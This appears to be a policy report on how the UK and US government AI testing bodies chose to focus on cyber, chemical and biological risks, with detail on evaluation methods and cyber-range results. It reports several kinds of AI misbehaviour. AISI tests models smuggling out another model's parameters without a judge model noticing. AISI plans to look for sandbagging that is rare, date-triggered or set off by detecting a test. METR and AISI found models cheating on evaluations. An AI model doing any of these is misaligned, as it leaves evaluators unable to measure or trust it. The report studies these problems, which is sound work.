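# The case for concentrating government AI evaluation on measurable catastrophic risks

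## Which government bodies test AI models, and how their remits narrowed

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and since late 2023 several governments have run them as well. The two government bodies most relevant here are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and a body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. The US body has had three names in three years. This report uses the middle one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for all its work since June 2025. Other countries have similar bodies. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 agreed on a network of institutes that includes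 Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union, among others.

AISI and CAISI both test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Both give priority to a few severe risks, above all cyber-attacks and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons or materials. The narrow focus is the policy of spending most government evaluation effort on a few severe risks for which tests exist. The UK, at least, started with a broader plan, which ranged from weapons science to biased chatbots.

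### What an evaluation involves

In a typical cyber task, evaluators build a small network of computers, seal it off from the internet and plant a flaw in one of the machines. They give the model tools for typing commands and reading the results, and a goal, such as retrieving a file that only an intruder could reach. A program then checks whether the model got the file. Because a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, the evaluators run the task many times and report the share of successes. The AI Security Institute reported in *Our Research Agenda* that its suite had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations. They cover finding software vulnerabilities, reconnaissance and writing malware, and the hardest require roughly the skill of a cybersecurity expert.

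Biology tasks often resemble written exams. Specialists describe a laboratory procedure that went wrong, including the details a working scientist would have, and the model has to find the fault and propose a remedy. Other specialists mark the answer against a scheme. No one does any laboratory work, so the score measures only whether the model can supply the practical know-how that people normally pick up in the lab. AISI publishes far less about this work than about its cyber tests. Its agenda lists "dual-use science" as a priority but omits the details.

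Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give on a test. Without it, a low score may mean only that the evaluators prompted the model poorly. The UK government called this error the "evaluation-capability gap" in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). AISI found that its quick automated tests often underestimate what a model can do at its best, so it also has teams of cyber and AI specialists work with the model by hand to find the least human help it needs to complete a task.

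Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other available help. Researchers usually measure it with an experiment that compares two groups. AISI plans one in which people with little cyber skill attempt a range of tasks, one group with an AI model and the other with only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. A model can score well on an exam and still give little uplift if a search engine would have helped the user nearly as much.

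Many evaluations are weak on validity, the degree to which a test score reflects the real-world risk it stands for. AISI acknowledged limits in its own test of how readily models help with crime. It wrote a set of requests, including one for guidance on embezzling from a company without alerting the auditors, and reworded them many times. Another language model then graded each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The institute noted that the test is text-only, covers a single exchange, and measures whether the model complies. It does not measure whether the reply would help an embezzler. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press, for *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, that a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will pass an agent that made a serious mistake on the way.

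### The UK institute

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the first AI Safety Summit, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its job was to test advanced models, research AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It would not regulate AI, certify any system as safe, or decide whether models could be released.

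The founding paper set out four areas for the first evaluations. "Dual-use capabilities" meant a model's ability to help malicious people with cyber-crime, biological or chemical science, persuasion and large disinformation campaigns. "Societal impacts" included psychological harm, privacy, effects on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. To test "system safety and security", evaluators would attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. The last area was loss of control, which means an AI system acting outside what its operators authorised, in ways they cannot readily stop. Evaluators would look for abilities such as deceiving overseers or copying itself. The government said the list was likely to expand as the institute grew.

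The UK government gave two reasons for testing AI models itself. The first was that most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, where no outsider could verify the results, so someone free of commercial pressure had to check. This reason applies to any harm a company might prefer not to find, including bias and psychological harm. The second was that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because such tests need "very sensitive knowledge". This reason supports limiting government tests to weapons and hacking. Much of the later argument over the narrow focus depends on which reason matters more.

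Fifteen months later, on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement explaining the change to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". He said it dealt with serious risks that have security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a letter that day to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) went a little further, saying that the institute "will not focus" on bias or freedom of speech. Those subjects would stay with other parts of his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge,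 which supports work on bias and discrimination in AI.

Kyle also told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to test. The written remit did narrow, but he may still have been right about the work itself, since a 2023 list of likely evaluations doesn't show that anyone ran many tests for bias.

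Kyle also expanded the institute's remit. He set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. His list of risks includes fraud, which is common and not catastrophic in any single case, so severity alone does not explain what is on it. Police, intelligence and defence officials already deal with everything on the list. Loss of control also stayed in the remit. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which says that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

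### The US centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, with voluntary agreements under which leading AI companies would share details of their models. In 2024 NIST added a consortium of companies and universities to advise on how to measure AI safety. On 3 June 2025, under President Trump, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which it described as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The department said that people had for too long used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security".

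According to SSTI, a non-profit that follows US science policy, CAISI's new remit is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. In doing so, it "will focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" limits the centre to dangers that someone can show, and tests exist for all three examples. The remit does not mention bias, psychological harm or loss of control, though "such as" leaves the centre free to add other demonstrable risks.

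Work on bias continued at NIST, as it did in Kyle's department. In May 2026 the agency dropped "safety" from its AI consortium's name, as FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One of the reorganised consortium's six task groups deals with the bias and limitations of generative tools, and another deals with chemical and biological security. Both governments took work on bias away from their specialist testers of frontier models and left it to other groups.

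CAISI's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), came from a government-wide change in terminology. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in most official communications, according to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026). NIST's web page about the field, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last edited on 30 September and has the new term in its title. CNA was using the centre's new name by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, so the renaming most likely happened in the two weeks after the order.

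The order changed only terminology. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties that SSTI printed in 2025, nearly word for word. "SI" replaces "AI", and references to NIST staff and organisations replace those to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The sentence about demonstrable risks is unchanged, including its three examples. Older publications keep the old name because Trump exempted historical documents, according to the text of the order that the Hindustan Times printed under *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The CAISSI page therefore still links to a "CAISI" assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, from the summer of 2026.

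### How narrow each body is in practice

AISI's research agenda, which it wrote after the renaming, names six risk domains. Cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse fit Kyle's description. The other three are wider. "Autonomous systems" covers loss of control, and AISI has built 50 tasks that test the smaller skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. One tests whether a model can smuggle out another model's parameters while doing a legitimate job, without being noticed by a language model acting as judge. "Human influence" covers AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people, and "societal resilience" covers the effects of AI systems spreading through the economy. The institute chooses its domains by the severity of the risk, its threat to national security, how much the most advanced models worsen it, and whether a government body is best placed to help.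 Those criteria favour work on weapons and hacking but also allow work on many other risks.

CAISI's remit leaves much less. The table sets the two bodies beside the UK plan of 2023.

| Risk | UK plan, 2023 | AISI's research agenda | CAISI's remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes, without published detail | Yes |
| Fraud and other crime | Cyber-crime only | Yes | Not on the list |
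| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | Yes | Only foreign influence through adversaries' models |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Not on the list |
| Wider effects on society | Yes | Yes | Not on the list |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | Not on the list |

On risk, the US remit is the clearer example of the narrow focus, so it is the better one for testing the arguments for that focus. But it is narrow only on risk, and CAISI could still spend much of its time on trade and competition. Only one of its six duties is testing dangerous capabilities. The others include writing voluntary standards, comparing American models with those of rivals, looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models and representing US interests against what the remit calls burdensome foreign regulation.

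The two bodies also differ in funding. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. By then CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking since August why the public reports had stopped. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter and so sidelining privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

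CAISI therefore gives neither side clear support. Its short list shows which risks a government chose when it wanted only demonstrable ones, but the centre is too small, and has been too quiet since the summer, to show how much a narrow focus can achieve with proper funding. AISI provides more evidence about results, but its focus is less narrow.

### The case and the charge against it

Defenders of the narrow focus rest their case on four claims:

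- Evaluators can measure cyber, chemical and biological capabilities well enough for a government to act on the results.
- Governments that distrust talk of AI safety will still accept and pay for tests of threats to national security.
- States hold knowledge about weapons and attacks that companies and universities lack, so some tests will happen in government or not at all.
- Testing these risks brings spillover, meaning benefits that carry over to the testing of other risks, because better elicitation and sounder methods are useful everywhere.

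The main criticism of the policy is that it reflects the streetlight effect, which is searching where it is easy to see instead of where what you want is likely to be. Critics can grant that a model's hacking skill is easier to score than its effect on a lonely user or an election, and still object that ease of scoring is a poor guide to where the most harm will occur.

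## What "measurable", "demonstrable" and "catastrophic" each select

Critics say evaluators focus on the risks that are easiest to measure. Whether that criticism is fair depends partly on why a risk is on an evaluator's list. Officials and defenders of the narrow focus tend to give several reasons at once, as if they all led to the same risks. Four reasons recur, and each would produce a different list on its own.

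A risk is measurable if a valid test for it exists. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets three standards for evaluations by companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Internal validity means the result reflects the ability being tested and not a flaw such as leaked answers. External validity means the result carries over to conditions outside the test. Reproducibility means other researchers get consistent results from the same set-up. Even a test that meets all three standards usually measures only what a model can do. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Harm also depends on who gets hold of the model and what defences they face.

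A risk is demonstrable if someone can already show the harm, or the capability behind it, with as little as one documented case or one successful run. Court records are enough to demonstrate fraud, but measuring how much a particular model adds to it is much harder.

A risk is catastrophic if its severity passes some threshold, whether or not anyone has seen it happen or knows how to test for it.

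A risk meets the national security criterion if it falls under the state's duty to protect, which in practice means that defence, intelligence or security agencies are already responsible for stopping it. Peter Kyle described that duty more broadly in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government press release that announced AISI's new name. He said that the main job of any government is "ensuring its citizens are safe and protected". Every serious harm would meet the criterion under that reading, so only the narrower one helps select risks.

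### A numerical threshold for "catastrophic"

California's legislators put figures on the word in SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of these outcomes:

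- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model did one of three things: gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

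The figure of 50 has no special scientific standing. An earlier draft, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, set the line at more than 100 people. Researchers set it far higher. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example, along with severe disruption to the global social and political order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. The word can therefore describe anything from an event that kills dozens of people to one that affects hundreds of millions.

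The words "single incident" probably exclude more than the figures do. A harm that killed 60 people one at a time over a year would fall outside the definition, as would one that slowly ruined a million households. The legislators also excluded risks from information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere. This is close to the idea of uplift, except that the other source can't be another foundation model, so a developer can't defend its model by showing that a rival's provides the same information.

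The clause on cyberattacks covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight but, oddly, not those in which a skilled hacker directs the model at each step. The EU's code covers both because its definition of cyber risk includes making attacks easier for malicious people.

### Seven cases

The table applies the four criteria to seven cases. "Partly" under "Measurable" means that valid tests exist for some of the skills or effects involved but not for the risk as a whole.

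| Case | Measurable | Demonstrable | Catastrophic | National security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | Partly | Capability only | Yes | Yes |
| Automated attack on a power grid | Mostly | In simulation | Depends on the threshold | Yes |
| Nuclear weapon design | Only with secret knowledge | Not in public | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Partly | Partly | Yes, at its worst | Contested |
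| Mass fraud | Partly | Yes | Not as a single incident | Contested |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Slow concentration of power | Not by testing a model | Partly | Contested | Contested |

For an engineered pathogen, an evaluator can show that a model solves a laboratory problem as well as a specialist does, though researchers dispute how well a written answer predicts success in the lab. No responsible government will demonstrate the remaining steps, since that would mean making the pathogen. On a strict reading, this makes biological weapons less demonstrable than fraud or emotional dependence on chatbots, which can be observed in ordinary people. CAISI nevertheless names biosecurity among its "demonstrable" risks, so the word must refer to a demonstrable capability. Emotional dependence is probably left off the list because it is not a national security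 risk.

To assess the risk of an attack on the power grid, AISI can watch a model break into a simulated network, and its agenda proposed larger simulations that include operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The severity of such an attack is contested. A long blackout could plausibly cost more than $1 billion, though lawyers might argue over whether lost business counts as lost property. Very few blackouts would kill several million people, so the same attack could be catastrophic under California's definition but fall short of Chin's example.

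Nuclear weapon design is clearly a catastrophic risk, and the state clearly has a duty to guard against it. An AI model's ability to help with it is hard to measure, because whoever writes and marks a realistic test needs to know how to design the weapon.

AISI tests whether models can copy themselves, and it also studies other skills that contribute to the risk of loss of control. In one study, human and AI players take turns as detective and target in a chat. The detective tries to work out the target's gender, while the target has instructions either to be honest or to deceive. AISI regards the ability to read and manipulate people as one of the steps that lead to loss of control. Evaluators still lack an accepted way to combine findings about separate skills into an estimate of the overall risk. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)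 lists loss-of-control risk assessment under its own heading among the research still to do.

Here the model may also defeat the test by deliberately underperforming, which AISI calls sandbagging. AISI plans to look for three forms of it: misbehaving so rarely that a small sample misses it, waiting to misbehave until the date shows that testing must be over, and holding back whenever the model detects an evaluation. A model could also sandbag on an exam question about chemistry, but there the main danger is a malicious user, who wants the model to perform well.

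People disagree about whether loss of control is a national security issue. Security agencies exist to stop hostile people, and a model that escapes its operators' control may have no foreign government or other enemy behind it. The British government still includes the risk in AISI's security work.

Total losses from mass fraud could easily pass $1 billion, but fraud usually consists of many small thefts, which a court probably would not treat as one incident. AISI tests whether models comply with criminal requests, but this covers only part of the risk, and the institute says it is uncertain which kinds of crime AI is most likely to scale up. Whether fraud counts as a national security risk depends on the country, since it is in AISI's remit but not in CAISI's.

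*Emotional dependence.* Researchers can measure attachment, but they have to study people over time because they learn little from testing a model alone. UK AISI runs laboratory studies of what it calls para-social relationships, one-sided bonds that leave users open to manipulation. According to the British technology trade association techUK, emotional dependence is one of three societal impacts in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Showing that attached users are worse off is harder than showing that they are attached, because it requires comparing them with similar people who did not use the chatbot.

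*Concentration of power.* Grey and Segerie describe fewer and fewer people controlling AI, and stress that this can happen without any single system behaving badly. An evaluator therefore has no particular model to test. Economists could track ownership and market share, and AISI's societal resilience team plans similar work using data on AI adoption, interviews and field observation. This is monitoring rather than model testing, and it needs different staff. Grey and Segerie count authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophe, but under SB 53 it would not qualify without a single deadly or costly incident. National security is an awkward criterion here because the state may be the one gaining power. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

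### The American, British and European lists

Chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyber-attack appear on the American, British and European lists. The lists differ on almost everything else.

The American list is the shortest, and it omits nuclear weapons, probably because another agency handles nuclear design. NIST has CAISI lead unclassified evaluations and coordinate with other agencies, including the Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads. The omission is not evidence that US officials worry less about nuclear weapons. The list also limits CAISI's work less than it appears to. By mid-November 2026, NIST had announced the centre's key practices for incident readiness and response in AI training and evaluation, a subject outside all three named risks.

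The British list is wider, and national security does not explain all six of its domains. AISI's other criteria, on severity and on what the most advanced models add, explain more of them.

The EU's code specifies four systemic risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Companies that sign the code must always assess these four, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains. They must also look for others, and the Commission's examples include risks to public mental health, which cover emotional dependence, risks to non-discrimination, and risks from the concentration of power. Unlike the other two lists, the EU's governs what companies assess, not how a government institute divides up its staff.

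The European code selects systemic risks by their characteristics, not by whether a test for them exists. A systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Speed, irreversibility and the power of a few people to cause great damage also count towards classifying a risk as systemic. The resulting list still resembles the American and British ones, which is some evidence that the risks were not chosen for ease of measurement alone. The evidence is weak, though, because the code took "international approaches" into account and could have inherited risks that others chose because they were easy to measure.

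The second draft of the European code required companies to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, but the final version left it out of its four specified risks. The reason is unlikely to be a lack of tests, since researchers have published tests of biased output for years. Perhaps the drafters decided that discrimination was not specific to the most advanced models, as older and weaker systems discriminate too. The decision was open to challenge under the Act itself, since the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the commissioner responsible for technology, quotes a recital that names harmful bias, disinformation and damage to democratic processes among possible systemic risks.

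### The thesis, and two stronger claims

Defenders of the narrow focus need only a modest thesis, that a public evaluator with limited staff should spend most of its effort where severity and testability are both high. Testability here means measurability, so the thesis uses two of the four criteria. It applies only to public bodies, so it leaves open what companies and universities should test. It also allows a minority of staff to work on something else. The limit on staff matters because an institute that doubled in size might run out of useful weapons tests and do better to hire psychologists. Staff are limited everywhere. Even the independent experts who drafted the EU's safety chapter, and who wanted a dramatic increase in staff, asked for a safety unit of 100 people at the Commission's AI Office.

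The thesis leaves out likelihood. The AI Act defines risk by both probability and severity, and ranking by severity alone can give a different order. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI-assisted pathogen would kill a million people and has a one in a thousand chance of appearing in a given year. Its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. A less dramatic harm that is certain to kill 1,000 people every year has the same expected toll, but ranking by severity alone would put the pathogen far ahead.

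Defenders can answer that nobody knows the one-in-a-thousand figure. Raman and colleagues observe that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes are very uncertain or rest on debatable assumptions. An institute knows more about how bad an event would be, and whether it has a test for it, than about how likely it is. Defenders can add that a government can correct a recurring harm after seeing it but gets no second chance with a pandemic. But uncertainty about a rare event doesn't justify ignoring good evidence about a common one, and the defenders' reply works only if the tests for the rare event change what someone does.

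The thesis ranks uses of an evaluator's time, though people often mistake it for a claim that other risks matter less. A risk can rank low because testing a model would reveal little about it. Concentration of power is the clearest example, since it might be among the gravest dangers in the table but is the least suited to a test. Government statements blur this distinction. The press release on AISI's renaming contrasts bias and freedom of speech with "the most serious risks posed by the technology", which implies that bias is not one of them. Raman and colleagues reject that ranking. They count large-scale discrimination and socioeconomic disruption among the outcomes that could be intolerable. Their list at first covered only malicious uses, and they extended it after workshops with outside experts.

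A still stronger claim is that no public body should test for the other risks at all. Neither government has followed it consistently. Both left work on bias with other officials, and UK AISI was still publishing research on human influence in June 2026, when it released a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. The stronger claim needs its own premise, such as that government tests for bias lead to government control of speech. Someone could accept that argument, which is about legitimate power, even if the tests for bias were excellent.

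The modest thesis can still lead to the same result as the stronger claim. If the narrow institute is the only public body with access to models before release, telling others to test for emotional dependence means little, because they can't test the models until they are public.

### The criteria behind each argument

The argument that governments should focus on weapons and hacking tests because those tests work relies on measurability. By itself, it would equally justify testing a model's arithmetic, so it needs a separate premise about severity.

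The argument about sceptical governments depends on risks being both demonstrable and relevant to national security. A minister who dismisses talk of AI safety can watch a model break into a network, and already pays agencies to prevent break-ins. In Britain, fraud meets both conditions at least as well as pathogens do. Loss of control meets them less well, because its worst form is hard to demonstrate and it involves no obvious enemy.

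The argument from secret knowledge is a national security argument in the narrow sense that the state knows things it cannot share. It is strongest for nuclear weapon design, which CAISI's unclassified remit leaves out, and weaker for hacking, because private security companies employ many of the experts.

The spillover argument also depends on measurability, but it doesn't require the risk to be catastrophic. Evaluators could learn to elicit capabilities better by running any demanding test with a reliable score, including a test of a harmless skill, so the argument supports careful testing but doesn't determine what to test.

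None of the four arguments establishes that cyber, chemical and biological attacks are worse than other harms. Defenders assume this when they call those attacks "catastrophic", so the threshold for that word matters a great deal. A serious cyber-attack meets California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but a threshold of several million deaths would exclude most cyber-attacks, even though hacking is the risk that evaluators can test best.

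## Can chemical, biological and cyber risks be measured well?

Defenders of the narrow focus say that evaluators should concentrate on cyber, chemical and biological risks because those risks are tractable, meaning that testers can make real progress on them. The tractability argument has three premises:

- A test for the dangerous capability exists.
- Its score tracks the real risk, so that a rise in the score means a rise in what an attacker could do.
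- The result arrives in time for someone to act on it.

The argument requires that good tests exist, that their scores reflect real-world risk, and that the results arrive in time to be useful. A score with no bearing on real networks is useless even if it comes early, and an accurate result is of little use a year after the model's release. Good cyber tests clearly exist, but there is dispute over what their scores mean and when they arrive. In biology, no test is both quick and realistic.

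### Measuring hacking by the length of the task

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how AISI calculates its best-known cyber figure, a doubling time. AISI starts with its "narrow suite" of self-contained hacking puzzles and gives each puzzle a length, the time a human expert would need to solve it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the puzzles and used expert estimates for the rest.

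AISI then runs each model on the whole suite, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task. From the success rates, it estimates the model's cyber time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

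Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models of each period to estimate how long the horizon takes to double. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon grows nearly threefold in a year at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. When AISI recalculated the later estimate leaving out each model in turn, it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software tasks of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Software engineering is a broader skill than hacking, so the similar result is some evidence that the trend isn't specific to AISI's puzzles.

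Two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat the trend. In May 2026 AISI said it could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, from December 2026, still gives the two older rates and adds only that the strongest newer models are improving faster. A newer figure is probably missing because the best models had become too capable for the test suite to measure.

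### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Carrying out a cyberattack is harder than solving separate puzzles because an intruder has to string many small successes together. AISI tests this ability in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. According to The Decoder, the range called "The Last Ones" has around 20 machines across four network sections, and the attack takes 32 steps. The model starts without login details and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

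UK AISI counts the attempts that complete the whole attack and the average number of steps completed, so it can measure progress before any model finishes. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model before Mythos Preview, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had completed.

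Since then AISI has built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on cyber defence. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections including endpoint protection (software that watches each machine for signs of attack), signed or encrypted internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. AISI had planted a way into the older ranges, but in Zero Energy the model had to find one itself.

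AISI announced on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed each time.

| Results published | Model | Range | Attempts that finished the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 (3 of 10 in AISI's May post) |
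| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mathur gives the run counts for Zero Energy in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. The figure of about five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra in several headlines came from a single run, which cost around $50. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, also reports that the median was 15.4 hours and $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

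Some of these results are much weaker than they look because they come from so few attempts. By a standard statistical calculation, 3 successes in 10 attempts fit a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and 2 in 10 fit a rate from about 3% to 56%. Nobody could tell from those counts whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 was the better hacker. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 did better on a set of shorter tasks. A result of 12 successes in 12 attempts is far more informative, since it puts the true rate at roughly 74% or more.

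### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test saturates when the best models pass nearly everything in it. AISI's narrow suite had reached that point by May 2026. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. The time-horizon method estimates the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, so it needs failures. If a model hardly ever fails, that length is beyond the suite's longest task, and AISI can't tell how far beyond.

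AISI accepts that its token cap makes its results understate what models can do, but keeps it, at a level it calls relatively low, so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, it says, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate time horizons. On its ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably still improve with more. The cap may also distort the trend, since recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did. AISI later reported that raising such limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move, so the 4.7-month doubling time depends partly on the cap of 2.5 million tokens.

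Harder tests are slow to build. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying "it was solved the first time we used it". AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test to last a lot longer. The length of task that models can handle also doubles about every five months, by the February estimate.

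Some tests are not yet saturated. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. In September 2026, its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's easy, medium and hard challenges but left most of the medium and hard ones unsolved, and that neither model solved any in the "elite" group. Hacking can therefore still be tested, but the evaluator has to keep paying for new tests as old ones saturate. A saturated test gives only a lower limit on a model's ability, and AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for this reason.

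### Cheating and test recognition

METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Cheating can inflate a score so much that it becomes meaningless. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

METR uses a time horizon like AISI's, but for software tasks and at a 50% success rate. It worked out the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol under three scoring rules:

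| What METR did with the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Counted them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The rows differ only in how the same behaviour is scored. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have, but nobody knows which is true. Excluding the attempts left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the resulting interval runs from a day and a half of work to more than five working years. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude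 Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, while counting cheating attempts as successes puts it far ahead of both. METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a single estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The estimate was imprecise but still usable, because it was good enough to place the model on the existing trend.

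METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and would not make AI research fully automatic. But it based this on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had given it. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR said that this review dealt with confidentiality and changed no conclusions, and it warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. A judgement that relies partly on the company's scores is a poor substitute for government testing if the reason for that testing is that companies can't be trusted to evaluate themselves.

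AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the problem directly affects a program focused on measurable catastrophic risks. Cheating is also hard to police in hacking tests, because good hackers find routes the designers didn't intend. When a model exploits a fault in the test, the evaluator must decide whether the model avoided the task or demonstrated the ability being tested.

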